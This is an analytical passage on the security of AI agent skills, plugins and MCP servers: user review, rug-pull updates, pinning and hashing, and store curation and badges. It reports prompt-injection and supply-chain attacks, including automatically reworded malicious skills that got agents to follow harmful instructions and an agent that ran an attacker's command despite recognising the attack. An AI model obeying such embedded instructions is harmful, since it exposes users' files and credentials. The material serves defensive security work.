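Kariryaa and colleagues then showed each participant a permission dialog from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and asked again what the extension could do. They scored answers about five actions that the permissions allowed, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong one, so scores could range from −5 to +5.

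| Dialog | How it describes access to web pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before seeing a dialog) | | 1.69 |
| Chrome | The extension can read and change all your data on websites | 2.60 |
| Firefox | It can access your data for all websites | 2.16 |
| Safari | It can read sensitive information, including passwords, phone numbers and credit cards | 1.29 |

The Safari dialog gave the most concrete examples but produced the lowest score. People who saw it understood the danger to passwords about as well as the others, but were less likely to realise that the permission also let the extension replace adverts or block pages. They seem to have read the examples as a complete list. Chrome's broader wording worked slightly better. Across all three dialogs, 30% of participants scored zero or less.

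Even these modest scores may overstate people's understanding. All the actions were possible, so someone who answered yes to everything would have received full marks. The sample was also young and well educated, with many people from computer science. The survey shows that ordinary users often underestimate an extension's powers, but it doesn't show whether a suspicious user can tell which powers are reasonable for a particular extension.

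Authors may not be able to fill this gap either. *I have no idea how to make it safer* interviewed 21 browser extension developers, many of whom sensed that their extensions carried security and privacy risks but lacked the knowledge or resources to deal with them. A store can require authors to describe a skill's risks, but even an honest author may not know them.

### Training, examples and labels

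Training looks most promising for developers, who already know how to inspect software and could learn from a short lesson to check a skill's instructions and settings too. Asking reviewers to think about security had a large effect, which suggests that part of the problem is inattention, and attention is easier to change than knowledge. But the reviewers in that experiment were asked only once. If every installation came with the same request, people would probably stop paying attention to it, as they do with other warnings.

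For everyone else, training takes too much time and effort for what it is likely to achieve. The classroom activity took two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and assumed an introductory course in cybersecurity. People adding their first skill on Claude's free plan will not do that. Even the participants with a security role in the MCP study missed nearly half of the malicious servers.

Clearer labels would help most with excessive authority. The label for approval-shortcut-agent could be "This skill lets the agent change or delete files during cleanup without asking you first". A beginner could understand it and decide whether the convenience was worth the risk. Kariryaa and colleagues found that most people preferred fuller descriptions to the browsers' existing wording for three of the four permissions they compared. The Safari results suggest that such a label should state the general power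 first and make clear that any examples are not a full list.

Someone still has to write the label accurately. That is fairly easy for a setting such as `always: true`, but harder for an instruction whose effect depends on how the agent interprets "related". Labels will also do little to expose malice, because an attacker will describe a harmful power as necessary for the job. A backup skill has good reason to read files and send them elsewhere, so an accurate label would list the same two powers for an honest backup skill and for one that steals files.

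Worked examples, which Wen's study of 878 skills found to be rare, have the same limitation, since an attacker can write one too.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle this by asking people to accept or refuse a mix of safe and dangerous skills, then counting both kinds of mistake. The simplest score is the share of dangerous skills they refuse minus the share of safe skills they refuse. A perfect reviewer scores one, while someone who guesses, accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. If every participant in the MCP study named four servers, the six participants with a security role scored about 0.34 and the whole group scored slightly below zero.

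Researchers already have much of the material for an experiment. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 13 public sources into a collection of 9,740 skills for testing detectors. The experiment would need skills with malicious code, skills with malicious instructions, and skills written in good faith that give the agent too much authority. It would also need safe skills that look alarming, because most skills on ClawHub mention some privileged action. Ideally, each dangerous skill would have a matching harmless version, as in *RuntimeTickets*.

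Establishing which extensions are dangerous also takes work. Two researchers behind *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) independently read 359 suspicious skills in full and settled their disagreements by discussion. They classed 82 as malicious skills hidden behind legitimate-looking functions. They needed a separate category for security research tools, which can be malicious or legitimate depending on the context. If trained reviewers need to discuss a case before agreeing on it, an experiment should not treat a user's disagreement simply as an error.

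The participants should include people who do not write software, and everyone should have a real task to finish, with a bonus for completing it and a penalty for installing something harmful. Most importantly, dangerous skills should be rare, and researchers should not tell participants how many there are. An experiment like this needs many participants. If one skill in 20 is dangerous and each participant judges 20, each person provides only one chance to measure detection, so estimating the detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 people. Comparing an ordinary store page with a clearer label, a reminder about security and a short lesson would take about 400 people, each spending 100 minutes if they gave every skill five minutes. This makes it easier to understand why Song and colleagues used an unrealistic share of malicious servers, which gave them 80 chances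 from 20 people.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) shows that this kind of scoring is practical. The study used 18 agent actions per participant, of which 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond what it called for. Wen and colleagues plan a larger classroom study that will collect students' worksheets and test the students on skills they have not seen. If it includes some safe skills, it could provide the first good measure of whether teaching people to review skills makes them better at it.

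## Whether a review stays valid after installation

Even a correct review covers only the version the user looked at. The extension, or something it fetches, can change after the user has accepted it, which is often called a rug pull. Reading more carefully at installation might not have helped.

### Updates from the author

Most changes are ordinary updates, and the user's chance of noticing one depends on how it arrives. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex update plugins automatically by default. A new version can therefore replace the reviewed one without the user doing anything.

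People who update by hand at least know they have updated, but they may not know what they received. The software company Red Hat (2026) says that if a plugin's version is not fixed, anyone who reruns the install command gets whatever the publisher's repository contains at that moment. A single malicious change left there reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Red Hat adds that users consent to the installation as a whole. They do not separately approve the script that a command calls or the MCP server that the script contacts, so they may never notice a change to either.

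### New answers from a remote server

A publisher can change a remote MCP server without touching the user's machine, so the tool descriptions may differ each time the agent connects. Invariant Labs pointed out in April 2025 that although some agents asked users to approve a server's tools at installation, the server could change the descriptions afterwards. The agent's software can alert the user to a change only if it keeps the old descriptions and compares them with the new ones. If a new description causes the agent to misuse a tool on another, trusted server, the agent's log shows only the trusted tool.

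A server can also change what its tools return without changing their descriptions, so a user who rechecked the descriptions would find no difference. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security-scanning tool that returns accurate results until the user trusts it, then returns an instruction to send a secret file to an outsider. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI ignored a plainly worded instruction of this kind, but when the researchers varied the wording automatically, it carried out nine of ten harmful tasks.

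### Web pages that change

The fourth instruction in calendar-tidy tells the agent to follow the steps on a booking page. Whoever controls that page can change what the skill does at any time without editing SKILL.md. The version number and changelog also stay the same, so the user gets no signal. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about this risk.

The attacker may be someone other than the skill's author. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found that some web addresses skill authors had used as placeholders in their examples now sent visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors got them, so a reviewer who opened the link could have seen nothing wrong. The figure of 349 counts skills that mention the addresses, whether or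 not any agent visited one.

### New owners

Registries that point to repositories elsewhere, such as skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, are more exposed to a change of owner than ClawHub, which stores the skills it lists. If an author abandons a repository, an outsider may be able to take over its address, and the old listing then leads to the outsider's files. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports seven abandoned repositories open to takeover, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

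That is about 0.05% of the 238,180 skills in the study, and Holzbauer and colleagues demonstrated a risk rather than widespread attacks. The security firm AIR gives a much higher figure. By its own count, in *Plugin4Shell*, 925 skills in use came under someone else's control through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. In either case, the listing can keep its name and install count without revealing the new owner.

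Repositories change over time. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills in the registries' indexes were no longer in the repositories the indexes pointed to. A missing skill is usually harmless, but it shows that some listings are not updated when the files behind them change.

An honest owner can also lose control without leaving. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by the security company Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker stole a software company's access tokens. Malware then spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories and into a package published under its name. In late November, AIR reported another campaign, in which look-alike skills stole developers' credentials and infected other software projects. The campaign affected 487 GitHub repositories, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及*, 2026).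 A stolen account is the hardest change to notice for someone who decided to trust a particular author, because the update comes from the author's real account.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, AIR published the results of its test on real users. It had released a skill that promised to build a landing page for a brand, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. After people installed the skill, AIR changed a web page that the skill directed agents to. Agents that followed the new page sent AIR their user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says it reached more than 26,000 agents.

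*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) supports parts of this account by tracing the skill on GitHub, including the request to add it to a popular collection and the review that followed. The file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. AIR is the only source for the number of agents and for the claims that some belonged to corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of them. AIR also has a commercial interest in the result. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the company sells a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers, and that it has raised $50 million.

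Hoppe found no malicious line in the skill, and its instructions were much like those an honest author would write for a new design tool. The one clue was that the linked site did not belong to Google, which makes the tool. A marketer who read every word would probably have approved the skill, and would have had no reason to look again when the linked page changed.

### Zenity's cloned skills

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack on users of an AI tool called Paperclip. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied Paperclip's repository under a similar name. By 5 July the copy's skills were on skills.sh, with files still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker changed the files so that agents following them would run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The skills trended on skills.sh during July. Vercel, which runs skills.sh,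 and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

By then, the registry's install counters for this family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million, according to Zenity, which calculated the total and reconstructed the events. The firm stresses that the total is not a count of separate users, and it does not know how many people the attack harmed.

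Most of these installations probably happened after the skills had turned malicious. On 11 July, the registry's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. Even at that rate every day since 5 July, the total by then would have been about 326,000, less than a fifth of the final count. Only the early users could have correctly judged a skill safe and later been harmed by a change to it. Everyone else installed a skill that was already harmful, and a good review that day could have caught it. The clean first week mattered for these later users because it gave the skills a record of installations and a place in the rankings.

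The attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other people spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious.

Removing a skill's listing does not remove the copies already on people's machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that people who already installed the skills have to delete them themselves. A user's review can therefore need revising even when their copy has not changed, because someone else has discovered what the skill does. Users who never hear about the discovery will keep the skill.

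### Fixing a version

The simplest way to avoid a harmful update is to refuse every update until someone has reviewed it. Many extensions are stored in repositories managed by Git, a program that keeps each saved version of a project, called a commit, under its own identifier. After a reviewer reads the files at one commit, the marketplace or the user pins the extension to that commit by recording its identifier. The agent should then install that commit even if the author publishes a newer one.

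Users who pin an extension have nothing more to do until they want a newer version, but they also miss fixes, including security fixes. When they upgrade, they have to review everything that has changed since the last version they read. A user who wrongly approved a malicious version and pinned it will keep running it.

Pinning a version works only if the agent enforces the pin. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw that let four popular coding agents run code other than the pinned version. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, according to Trent. Microsoft had not released a fix for the Copilot client when AIR published its findings. Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw and directed users to another product, Antigravity. Marketplaces could not fully solve the problem, so users had to update or replace the agent.

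### Recording a hash

Pinning a repository has no effect on a remote server, which runs on the publisher's machines. A cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from text or a file, can help with part of that problem. Changing even one character of the input gives a different hash, and with a sound method it is practically impossible to make a second file with the same hash.

When the user approves an extension, the agent's software calculates and stores

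h₀ = H(approved content)

Before each later use, it calculates

h₁ = H(current content)

and loads the extension only if h₁ = h₀. If someone alters the address in calendar-tidy's backup script by one letter, the two strings differ and the skill does not load. Invariant Labs proposed the same check for tool descriptions, which would catch a server that rewrote them after approval. It would not catch a server that kept its descriptions and began returning harmful answers.

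Linked pages are harder to protect. An agent could store a hash of the booking page, but the check would fail every day because the page's free times change. If the necessary instructions rarely change, an author could instead copy them into the skill's folder, where a pin and a hash would cover them. But a copy of a new tool's documentation soon goes out of date, so an honest author has a good reason to link to the original.

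### Asking again and showing the difference

A failed hash check shows that something has changed, but not what. The check fails the same way whether the author fixed a spelling mistake or added a new destination for the user's data. The agent can then keep the old version, if it has one, or ask the user to approve the new one. For that request to be useful, the agent needs a copy of the approved text so it can show which lines the author added or removed.

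How much a user has to re-review depends on how often extensions change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that at least 40% of skill files had been revised, typically twice. A user with ten skills might therefore have four that are each updated twice. The table is based on the 5.4 minutes it takes to read a median skill folder and an assumed one minute to read a short list of changes.

| Remedy | What the user does about the eight updates | Reading time |
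|---|---|---|
| Keep the pinned versions | Nothing, and goes without repairs | None |
| Pin, then upgrade each changed skill once | Rereads four folders | 22 minutes |
| Ask again at every change, without showing it | Rereads a folder eight times | 43 minutes |
| Ask again and show the difference | Reads the changed lines eight times | 8 minutes |

Reading all ten skills for the first time takes 54 minutes, so reviewing them again after an update takes little time by comparison if users are shown what changed. The estimate excludes updates that change a script but not SKILL.md, which would take longer to judge.

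If the agent asked users to approve every revision, nearly half the requests would be for changes that altered no rule or procedure, based on Wang and colleagues' figures. Users would soon pay less attention to the requests. Asking only about changes that add a web address, a script or a new permission would reduce the number of requests, but it might let through a harmful change to an ordinary sentence, such as "move any event that seems flexible".

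A beginner can also see that the backup now goes to a different address without knowing who owns either one, and so be unable to judge the change. A list of changes is little help to someone who never understood the original version. An attacker could also spread a harmful change over several updates that each look harmless.

### Agents that install extensions themselves

These remedies all start from a version that a person has approved, but some agents find and install skills without asking anyone. Zhang and colleagues report that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub in early 2026 was "Find Skills", which lets an OpenClaw agent browse for skills and add them as needed. Holzbauer and colleagues point out that agents may also find skills elsewhere, such as on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for bots.

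When Find Skills works as described, the user reviews one skill and in effect approves every skill the agent later adds, including some that may not have existed at the time of the review. The download ranking does not show how often agents used Find Skills, or how many users had told their agent to ask before adding a skill.

The agent is then the only reviewer left. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on three models and gave it ten malicious skills from ClawHub. With each model, the agent followed the harmful instructions in only one of the ten. The researchers then reworded the skills automatically, making up to 20 attempts for each.

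| Model running OpenClaw | Original skills followed | Reworded skills followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In one case, the agent recognised that a skill was probably an attack but still ran the attacker's command. The sample was only ten skills, and newer models may resist such attacks better. Even so, the results are a reason not to count an agent's willingness to install a skill as a review.

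Pins and hashes are of limited use here. An agent can record both for each skill it adds, but they only preserve whichever version it chose. Asking the user before each installation would bring a person back into the decision, but it would interrupt another task to ask about a skill the user had not looked for. A user could instead limit the agent to a list of skills they have already reviewed. That would keep the review meaningful but give up most of the benefit of searching ClawHub's 68,000 listings.

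## Whether curated stores and outside auditors do better

Few users could compile a list of reviewed skills themselves, but a curated store can provide one. Its operator can verify the publisher's identity, scan the extension automatically, or have a person examine it. Each check catches different problems, and the main distribution channels combine them very differently.

### What the main channels check in late 2026

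ClawHub is open to publishers and relies mostly on automated audits. According to OpenClaw, each skill's audit combines two outside scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, with OpenClaw's own system, ClawScan. The audit mainly checks whether an extension's name, summary, requested powers and contents are consistent with each other. The result is usually Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level shows how much power the extension has. For example, a skill that posts to the user's blog can get a Review even if no one suspects its author.

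When ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, OpenClaw said that skills judged benign would be approved automatically and malicious ones would be blocked from download. Suspicious skills stayed available with a warning, which left users to judge the hardest cases. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report a published listing, and severe findings can hide it until someone has reviewed the issue. Publishers who repeatedly trigger abuse signals get a warning and may then be banned automatically.

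The official MCP registry checks little beyond a publisher's identity. Publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which stops a stranger from publishing under a well-known company's domain. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its listings. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, those who use the data should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. The registry is meant for marketplaces rather than end users, so its limited checks do little harm if the marketplaces check the servers themselves.

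Anthropic reviews plugins more closely than connectors. It scans a new connector automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. If the connector seems especially useful, Anthropic may promote it to "Verified" after reviewers have tested whether every tool works, but it states that the label "isn't a security audit". For plugins, Anthropic scans every version, and a person reads any version that the scan flags. By default, a reviewer also has to publish each version that passes, although Anthropic can let later versions go live automatically.

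OpenAI has the strictest identity check of the four. Publishers verify their identity as a person or a business, and those with an MCP server also prove that they control its domain. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automatic scans of skills and tools, followed by a check by a review team. If a plugin has a server, its developer supplies a test account, a video, five tasks the plugin should complete and three it should not.

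| Channel | Identity | Automated scan | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Publisher's account | Every release | After reports or severe findings |
| Official MCP registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | Left to other sites | Maintainers can remove a listing |
| Anthropic connectors | Contact details and control of the server's domain | On submission | Test of each tool, for Verified only |
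| Anthropic plugins | GitHub account with write access to the repository | Every version | Flagged versions; by default, a reviewer publishes the rest |
| OpenAI plugins | Verified person or business; control of any server's domain | Skills and tools, then daily scans of tools | Review team before publication |

Calendar-tidy would have trouble getting into Anthropic's directory. Its fourth instruction, to follow the steps on a booking page, appears to break the directory policy's rule against having Claude fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources. The undisclosed copy of the calendar could also fail the security scan, which has a category for data sent to an undisclosed destination. Users would not have to notice either problem themselves. The rule against outside instructions can also protect them if the page changes later, which reading the original page cannot do.

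### The 2025 upload test

To find out what gets listed in practice, Song and colleagues submitted a suspicious MCP server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, three sites that collect server listings from elsewhere. In June 2025, Smithery listed over 7,000 servers, MCP.so over 13,000 and Glama over 5,000.

The server had one tool, which reported the weather. Its code contained a harmless function called `get_weather_forecast` and, below many blank lines, a second function with one letter missing from its name. The tool called the misspelled function. An attacker could have put any code there, but the researchers included nothing harmful. They also stated in the project's documentation that the server simulated malicious behaviour, and explained how.

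All three sites accepted the server without a warning. Smithery marks servers as "scanned" after automated tools have inspected them. Glama gives each server a security label, and it labelled this one "safe to use".

The server contained no harmful code, so a scanner that looked only for such code could reasonably have passed it. But anyone who read the documentation would have known to ask questions. The test is therefore better evidence that nobody read the submission than that the sites would have missed working malware. It also involved only one server, which Song and colleagues removed afterwards.

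Researchers had already got a similar result from browser stores for *Botnet in the Browser* (2017). They submitted extensions that could take commands from their own web server, including one built for phishing, and noted in comments that the code was for research. Chrome's mostly automated process approved its extension quickly. Firefox's process, which included a manual stage, took longer but also approved the one it received. Manual review therefore doesn't guarantee that a store will catch a harmful extension, particularly if the reviewer sees tidy code with a plausible explanation.

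Some directories now have stricter stated checks than the aggregation sites in the 2025 test. Those sites mainly asked for a server's name and GitHub address, whereas OpenAI now asks for a verified identity, a working test account and proof of domain ownership. ClawHub, which had no security review in early February 2026, now audits every release. The official MCP registry would still list a server like the test one if its publisher controlled the GitHub account. The test covered only Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, so this comparison does not show that those sites have improved. Stricter procedures also do not show how many attacks still get through, and Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub after automatic screening had begun. Repeating the upload test on the new directories, with their operators' consent, would be a cheap way to find out.

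### Apple's record

Phone app stores have reviewed submissions for much longer and on a much larger scale. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, about 25,000 a day, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. ClawHub gained about 350 listings a day in the spring of 2026. Volume alone therefore does not make central review impossible, though Apple has far more money to spend on it than a free registry does.

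Apple rejected 2,093,244 submissions, or 23%. About 65% of these broke a rule on performance and only 7% broke one on safety, a category that also covers pornography, so most were not attacks. An app can be submitted several times and break several rules, so none of these figures measures the share of apps that are dangerous. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives more relevant counts, reporting over 22,000 rejections for hidden or undocumented features and over 443,000 for privacy violations.

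Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit financial fraud. These are rug pulls too, and they happened even though Apple reviews both new apps and updates. That number equals about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in the store. If Apple's two reports count apps in the same way, these apps make up about two-thirds of the 90,608 it removed for fraud.

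The 59,000 removals show that Apple keeps checking apps after approving them, and that approval alone was not enough. They do not show how long the apps stayed up, how many people lost money, or how many such apps Apple has yet to find. All the figures come from Apple, which has an interest in presenting large numbers of blocked threats as success. IBTimes UK criticised Apple for omitting error rates, amid developers' complaints that fraud filters catch legitimate apps.

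Appeals offer a little evidence about wrongful removals. Developers appealed 26,305 app removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or about one for every 62 appeals. Apple says most of the appeals concern apps it removed for illegality or fraud. But Apple also judged the appeals, so the low restoration rate could mean either that its removals were accurate or that it was reluctant to reverse them.

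### The Chrome Web Store

Better evidence comes from *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024), an outside study of 366,617 browser extensions collected from the Chrome Web Store between March 2020 and March 2024. The researchers also obtained the labels Google attaches to extensions it takes down, which separate malware from lesser policy violations.

By the end, 52% of the extensions had left the store. Google had taken down 79% of those, about 150,000 extensions, or 41% of the whole collection. It had labelled 5,647 extensions as malware, so most of the takedowns were for other reasons.

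It was also slow. Extensions that broke the rules typically stayed up for months or even years after the offending version appeared. Zenity's cloned skills stayed up on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious. That is a shorter time, but one case doesn't show how long malicious skills usually stay up on a registry.

Moreno and colleagues then searched for extensions that closely resembled ones Google had already taken down. They found 17,021 still available, nearly a tenth of the extensions left in the store. Of these, 86% were identical or extremely similar to removed extensions, and 11% came from publishers with at least one earlier removal.

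An honest extension can resemble a malicious one because an attacker copied it, so resemblance alone does not prove a violation. The researchers confirmed violations by hand in a subset of 180. Many of the offending extensions were also more of a nuisance than a danger. In the largest groups of similar extensions, 83% replaced the page that opens in a new tab. For these reasons, the 17,021 figure is not a count of attacks that Google missed.

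Still, a store that has removed an extension can compare new submissions with it, which is much easier than recognising a new kind of attack. February's campaign on ClawHub used 335 listings, and a registry that had identified one of them could have searched for the rest. Users cannot do this because they do not see what the store has removed. The same study found that 95% of the extensions Google labelled as malware were missing from the records of VirusTotal, an outside scanner, so checking there would rarely have warned users about them.

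Google's ability to disable installed extensions is another advantage over most agent registries. Since version 117, Chrome has disabled extensions on users' computers when Google labels them as malware. After the attack on Paperclip's users, people had to delete the skills themselves. Anthropic's arrangements fall between these two. When a developer delists a plugin, people who have installed it stop getting updates, and their copy "may be removed". If a store discovers an attack late, the power to disable installed copies may matter more than a slightly better initial check.

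### Changes after a store's review

Apple's 59,000 removals suggest that reviewing an extension once is not enough. OpenAI checks MCP servers for changes using a method similar to the comparison of tool descriptions that Invariant Labs proposed, but OpenAI does the comparing instead of the user's agent. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company stores a copy of each approved tool definition and regularly fetches the current one. If a developer changes a tool, users keep the old definition until the new one passes automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until they pass, and deleted tools disappear at the next scan.

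This removes most of the re-reading described earlier, since users get no prompt over a corrected spelling mistake. But it covers only the definitions, so it would miss a server that keeps its approved descriptions and starts returning harmful answers. OpenAI could test for this by calling the tools regularly, but a malicious server might detect the test account and return harmless answers to it.

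Anthropic has more control over plugins than over connectors because it reads plugin files from a repository. Its directory keeps serving the last published version of a plugin until a new one is published, and if a new version fails the security scan, all later versions wait for a reviewer. Anthropic promises to keep reviewing connectors but warns users that developers can change the tools at any time.

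### Badges and adverse selection

A store's check can still do harm if people trust its label more than the check deserves, because a label such as "safe to use" gives them a reason not to read the code. At least 14 of the 20 participants in Song and colleagues' study said that ratings, verified icons and platforms' own assurances about security could make them more trusting.

Ratings are weak grounds for trust. Zheng and colleagues note that community ratings and download counts do not reliably identify malicious code, and Apple says it blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025. Fraud on that scale suggests that ratings influence users.

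Sites that carry a trust badge can be less trustworthy than those without one. The economist Benjamin Edelman showed this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Edelman checked sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Among the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

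The explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to obtain something are those who should not have it. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop, which customers already trust. If the issuer checks applicants only lightly, having a seal mostly means that a site wanted one. BBBOnLine, a stricter programme, did not have this problem, and its certified sites were slightly more trustworthy than average.

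The same logic can be written as a formula for extensions:

odds with badge = odds before × (aₘ / aₛ) × (pₘ / pₛ)

"Odds" means the odds that an extension is malicious. Here aₘ and aₛ are the chances that malicious and safe publishers apply for the badge, and pₘ and pₛ are their chances of passing the check if they apply.

An auditor can catch many malicious extensions and still issue a misleading badge. Suppose 1% of extensions in a registry are malicious, attackers are three times as likely as other developers to apply for a badge, and 95% of safe applicants pass. If the auditor catches half of the malicious applicants, about 1.6% of badged extensions are malicious, compared with 1% of the whole registry. If it catches 90%, the share falls to about 0.3%. The auditor has to catch about 68% for badged extensions to be as safe as the registry average.

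Adverse selection is weaker when publishers cannot choose to apply. If a store audits every listing, as ClawHub does, aₘ and aₛ are equal, and any check that rejects malicious extensions more often than safe ones improves the odds that an approved extension is safe. Developers also cannot apply for Anthropic's Verified label on connectors, because Anthropic selects candidates by their usefulness to users. This selection also focuses human effort where it protects the most people, provided that attackers cannot fake the signs of usefulness, as they may have done with install counts elsewhere. Obscure connectors are left to the automatic scan.

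Even if a badge made every user stop reviewing extensions, the loss might be small, because user review stops about 5% of malicious installations by the earlier rough estimate. A store that blocked 10% would do better, even if its users reviewed nothing. The danger is greater if the badge also persuades people to install extensions they would otherwise have skipped, or to give extensions access to more important accounts.

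### Who pays, and what a label certifies

TRUSTe was paid by the websites it certified, so it lost money when it refused an applicant. The agent directories do not have that conflict. Anthropic charges nothing for a place in its connector directory and says it never will. But store operators still have two reasons to keep reviews light. They pay for the reviews themselves, and they want a large catalogue because extensions make their agents more useful.

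An auditor can instead charge the people who rely on its findings. PolicyLayer, a company that grades MCP servers, lets anyone search individual records and sells access to the full data, normally for $499 a month. It publishes the evidence for each problem it flags and lets developers dispute it. Customers who pay for accurate grades have a reason to complain about lenient ones. The price suits companies building products, but not individual users. They would benefit only from the free records or from a store that bought the data.

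In 2026, "verified" and similar labels on agent extensions meant different things in different places, so a user who learned what one label meant could not assume the same of another. On an Anthropic connector, "verified" meant that the tools worked and met the directory's policy at the time of review. Anthropic said that "Anthropic Verified" on a plugin meant an additional review of quality and safety, but that there were limits to what it could review. OpenAI's badge covered quality, reliability and usefulness. In the official MCP registry, verification covered only the ownership of a name.

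Some checks behind these badges have little to do with security. *Verified Plugins Program*, an account of one marketplace's scheme, lists automatic tests for a licence field and a README file of over 200 words, both of which an attacker can pass in a minute. The scheme also includes a manual review, which covers, among other things, whether the plugin's permissions are justified. That review is the part a user should care about, but the badge combines it with the automatic tests into a single mark.

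An audit's details can also be more worrying than its label. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawsec-clawhub-checker* (2026), an outside audit displayed on skills.sh, gives the skill a Pass and a risk level of "SAFE". Its analysis notes that the skill runs commands, downloads outside data, and alters another installed skill during set-up to add its own checks. These powers may well be justified, since the skill is a security tool, but a user who read only "SAFE" would not know that installing it changes another skill.

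That audit is dated 24 February 2026, which is more information than a checkmark alone would give. To rely on it, users need to know that they are installing the copy the auditor examined. If the label included the audited commit's identifier or a hash of the files, the agent's software could check this automatically. For a remote server, there is no complete set of files to identify, so a certificate can cover its tool definitions and its behaviour during the test, and should expire soon.

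### Delay, exclusion and the operator's power

Review takes time, and OpenAI gives developers no estimate of how long. It does not accept requests for faster review of new plugins or updates. Anthropic says its Verified review is slower than its automatic one. When a reviewer has to publish every version, security fixes wait in the same queue as cosmetic changes. A store could shorten the delay for security fixes by prioritizing those for known flaws, but attackers would then describe their updates as urgent fixes.

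Stores also exclude whole categories of software. Anthropic does not normally accept tools that transfer money, generate images, video or audio with AI models, or carry advertising. Excluding payment tools improves security, since a malicious one could empty an account. The other exclusions have more to do with the kind of directory Anthropic wants to run. Publishers of excluded software can only distribute it elsewhere.

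The operators reserve wide discretion. Anthropic may remove software from its directories at any time and for any reason, without liability to the developer. OpenAI has similar terms and need not give notice. Both companies offer appeals but decide them themselves. Some discretion is hard to avoid, because an operator facing a fast-moving attack needs to be able to act before the developer has had a hearing, but the same clause would also let it remove a competitor's software.

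Stores can also change their review rules. In April 2026 Anthropic promised "one review process for everyone" in its partnership FAQ and said no connector would have a preferred designation. By November it had introduced two labels, with a more thorough review for the connectors it judged most useful and certain features reserved for those that passed. There are good reasons to concentrate scarce reviewers on popular connectors, but a developer who relied on the earlier promise would have found that connectors no longer competed on equal terms.

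Governments can also use a curated store's control over distribution to get software removed. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps in response to official demands, 1,213 of them in Russia, but only from the store in the country concerned. Open registries can face such demands too, but an author whose skill is removed from one registry can publish it on another.

### Extensions from outside the store

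The freedom to publish elsewhere is also the main limit on how well a store can protect users. The credential-stealing campaign that AIR reported in late November 2026 used fake Claude Code plugins as well as skills, according to Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026). Someone who installs a plugin directly from a GitHub repository bypasses Anthropic's directory, including the scans and reviewers that might have stopped the attack.

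Unlike these directories, Apple enforces limits on what users can install from outside its store. It reports blocking 2.9 million attempts in a single month to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved alternatives. Claude users, by contrast, can add any connector whose web address they know. Anthropic does not review these "custom connectors", which use the same technology as listed ones, and users can grant them the same access.

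A strict store may push the riskiest extensions outside it. OpenAI's public directory does not accept plugins with hooks, which run commands automatically. OpenAI tells developers who need hooks to distribute the plugin for manual installation in the Codex desktop app. A person who wants an agent to move money will not find a tool for it in Anthropic's directory and may look on GitHub instead. These exclusions protect users who stay in the store, but users who leave it choose among powerful tools with no reviewer.

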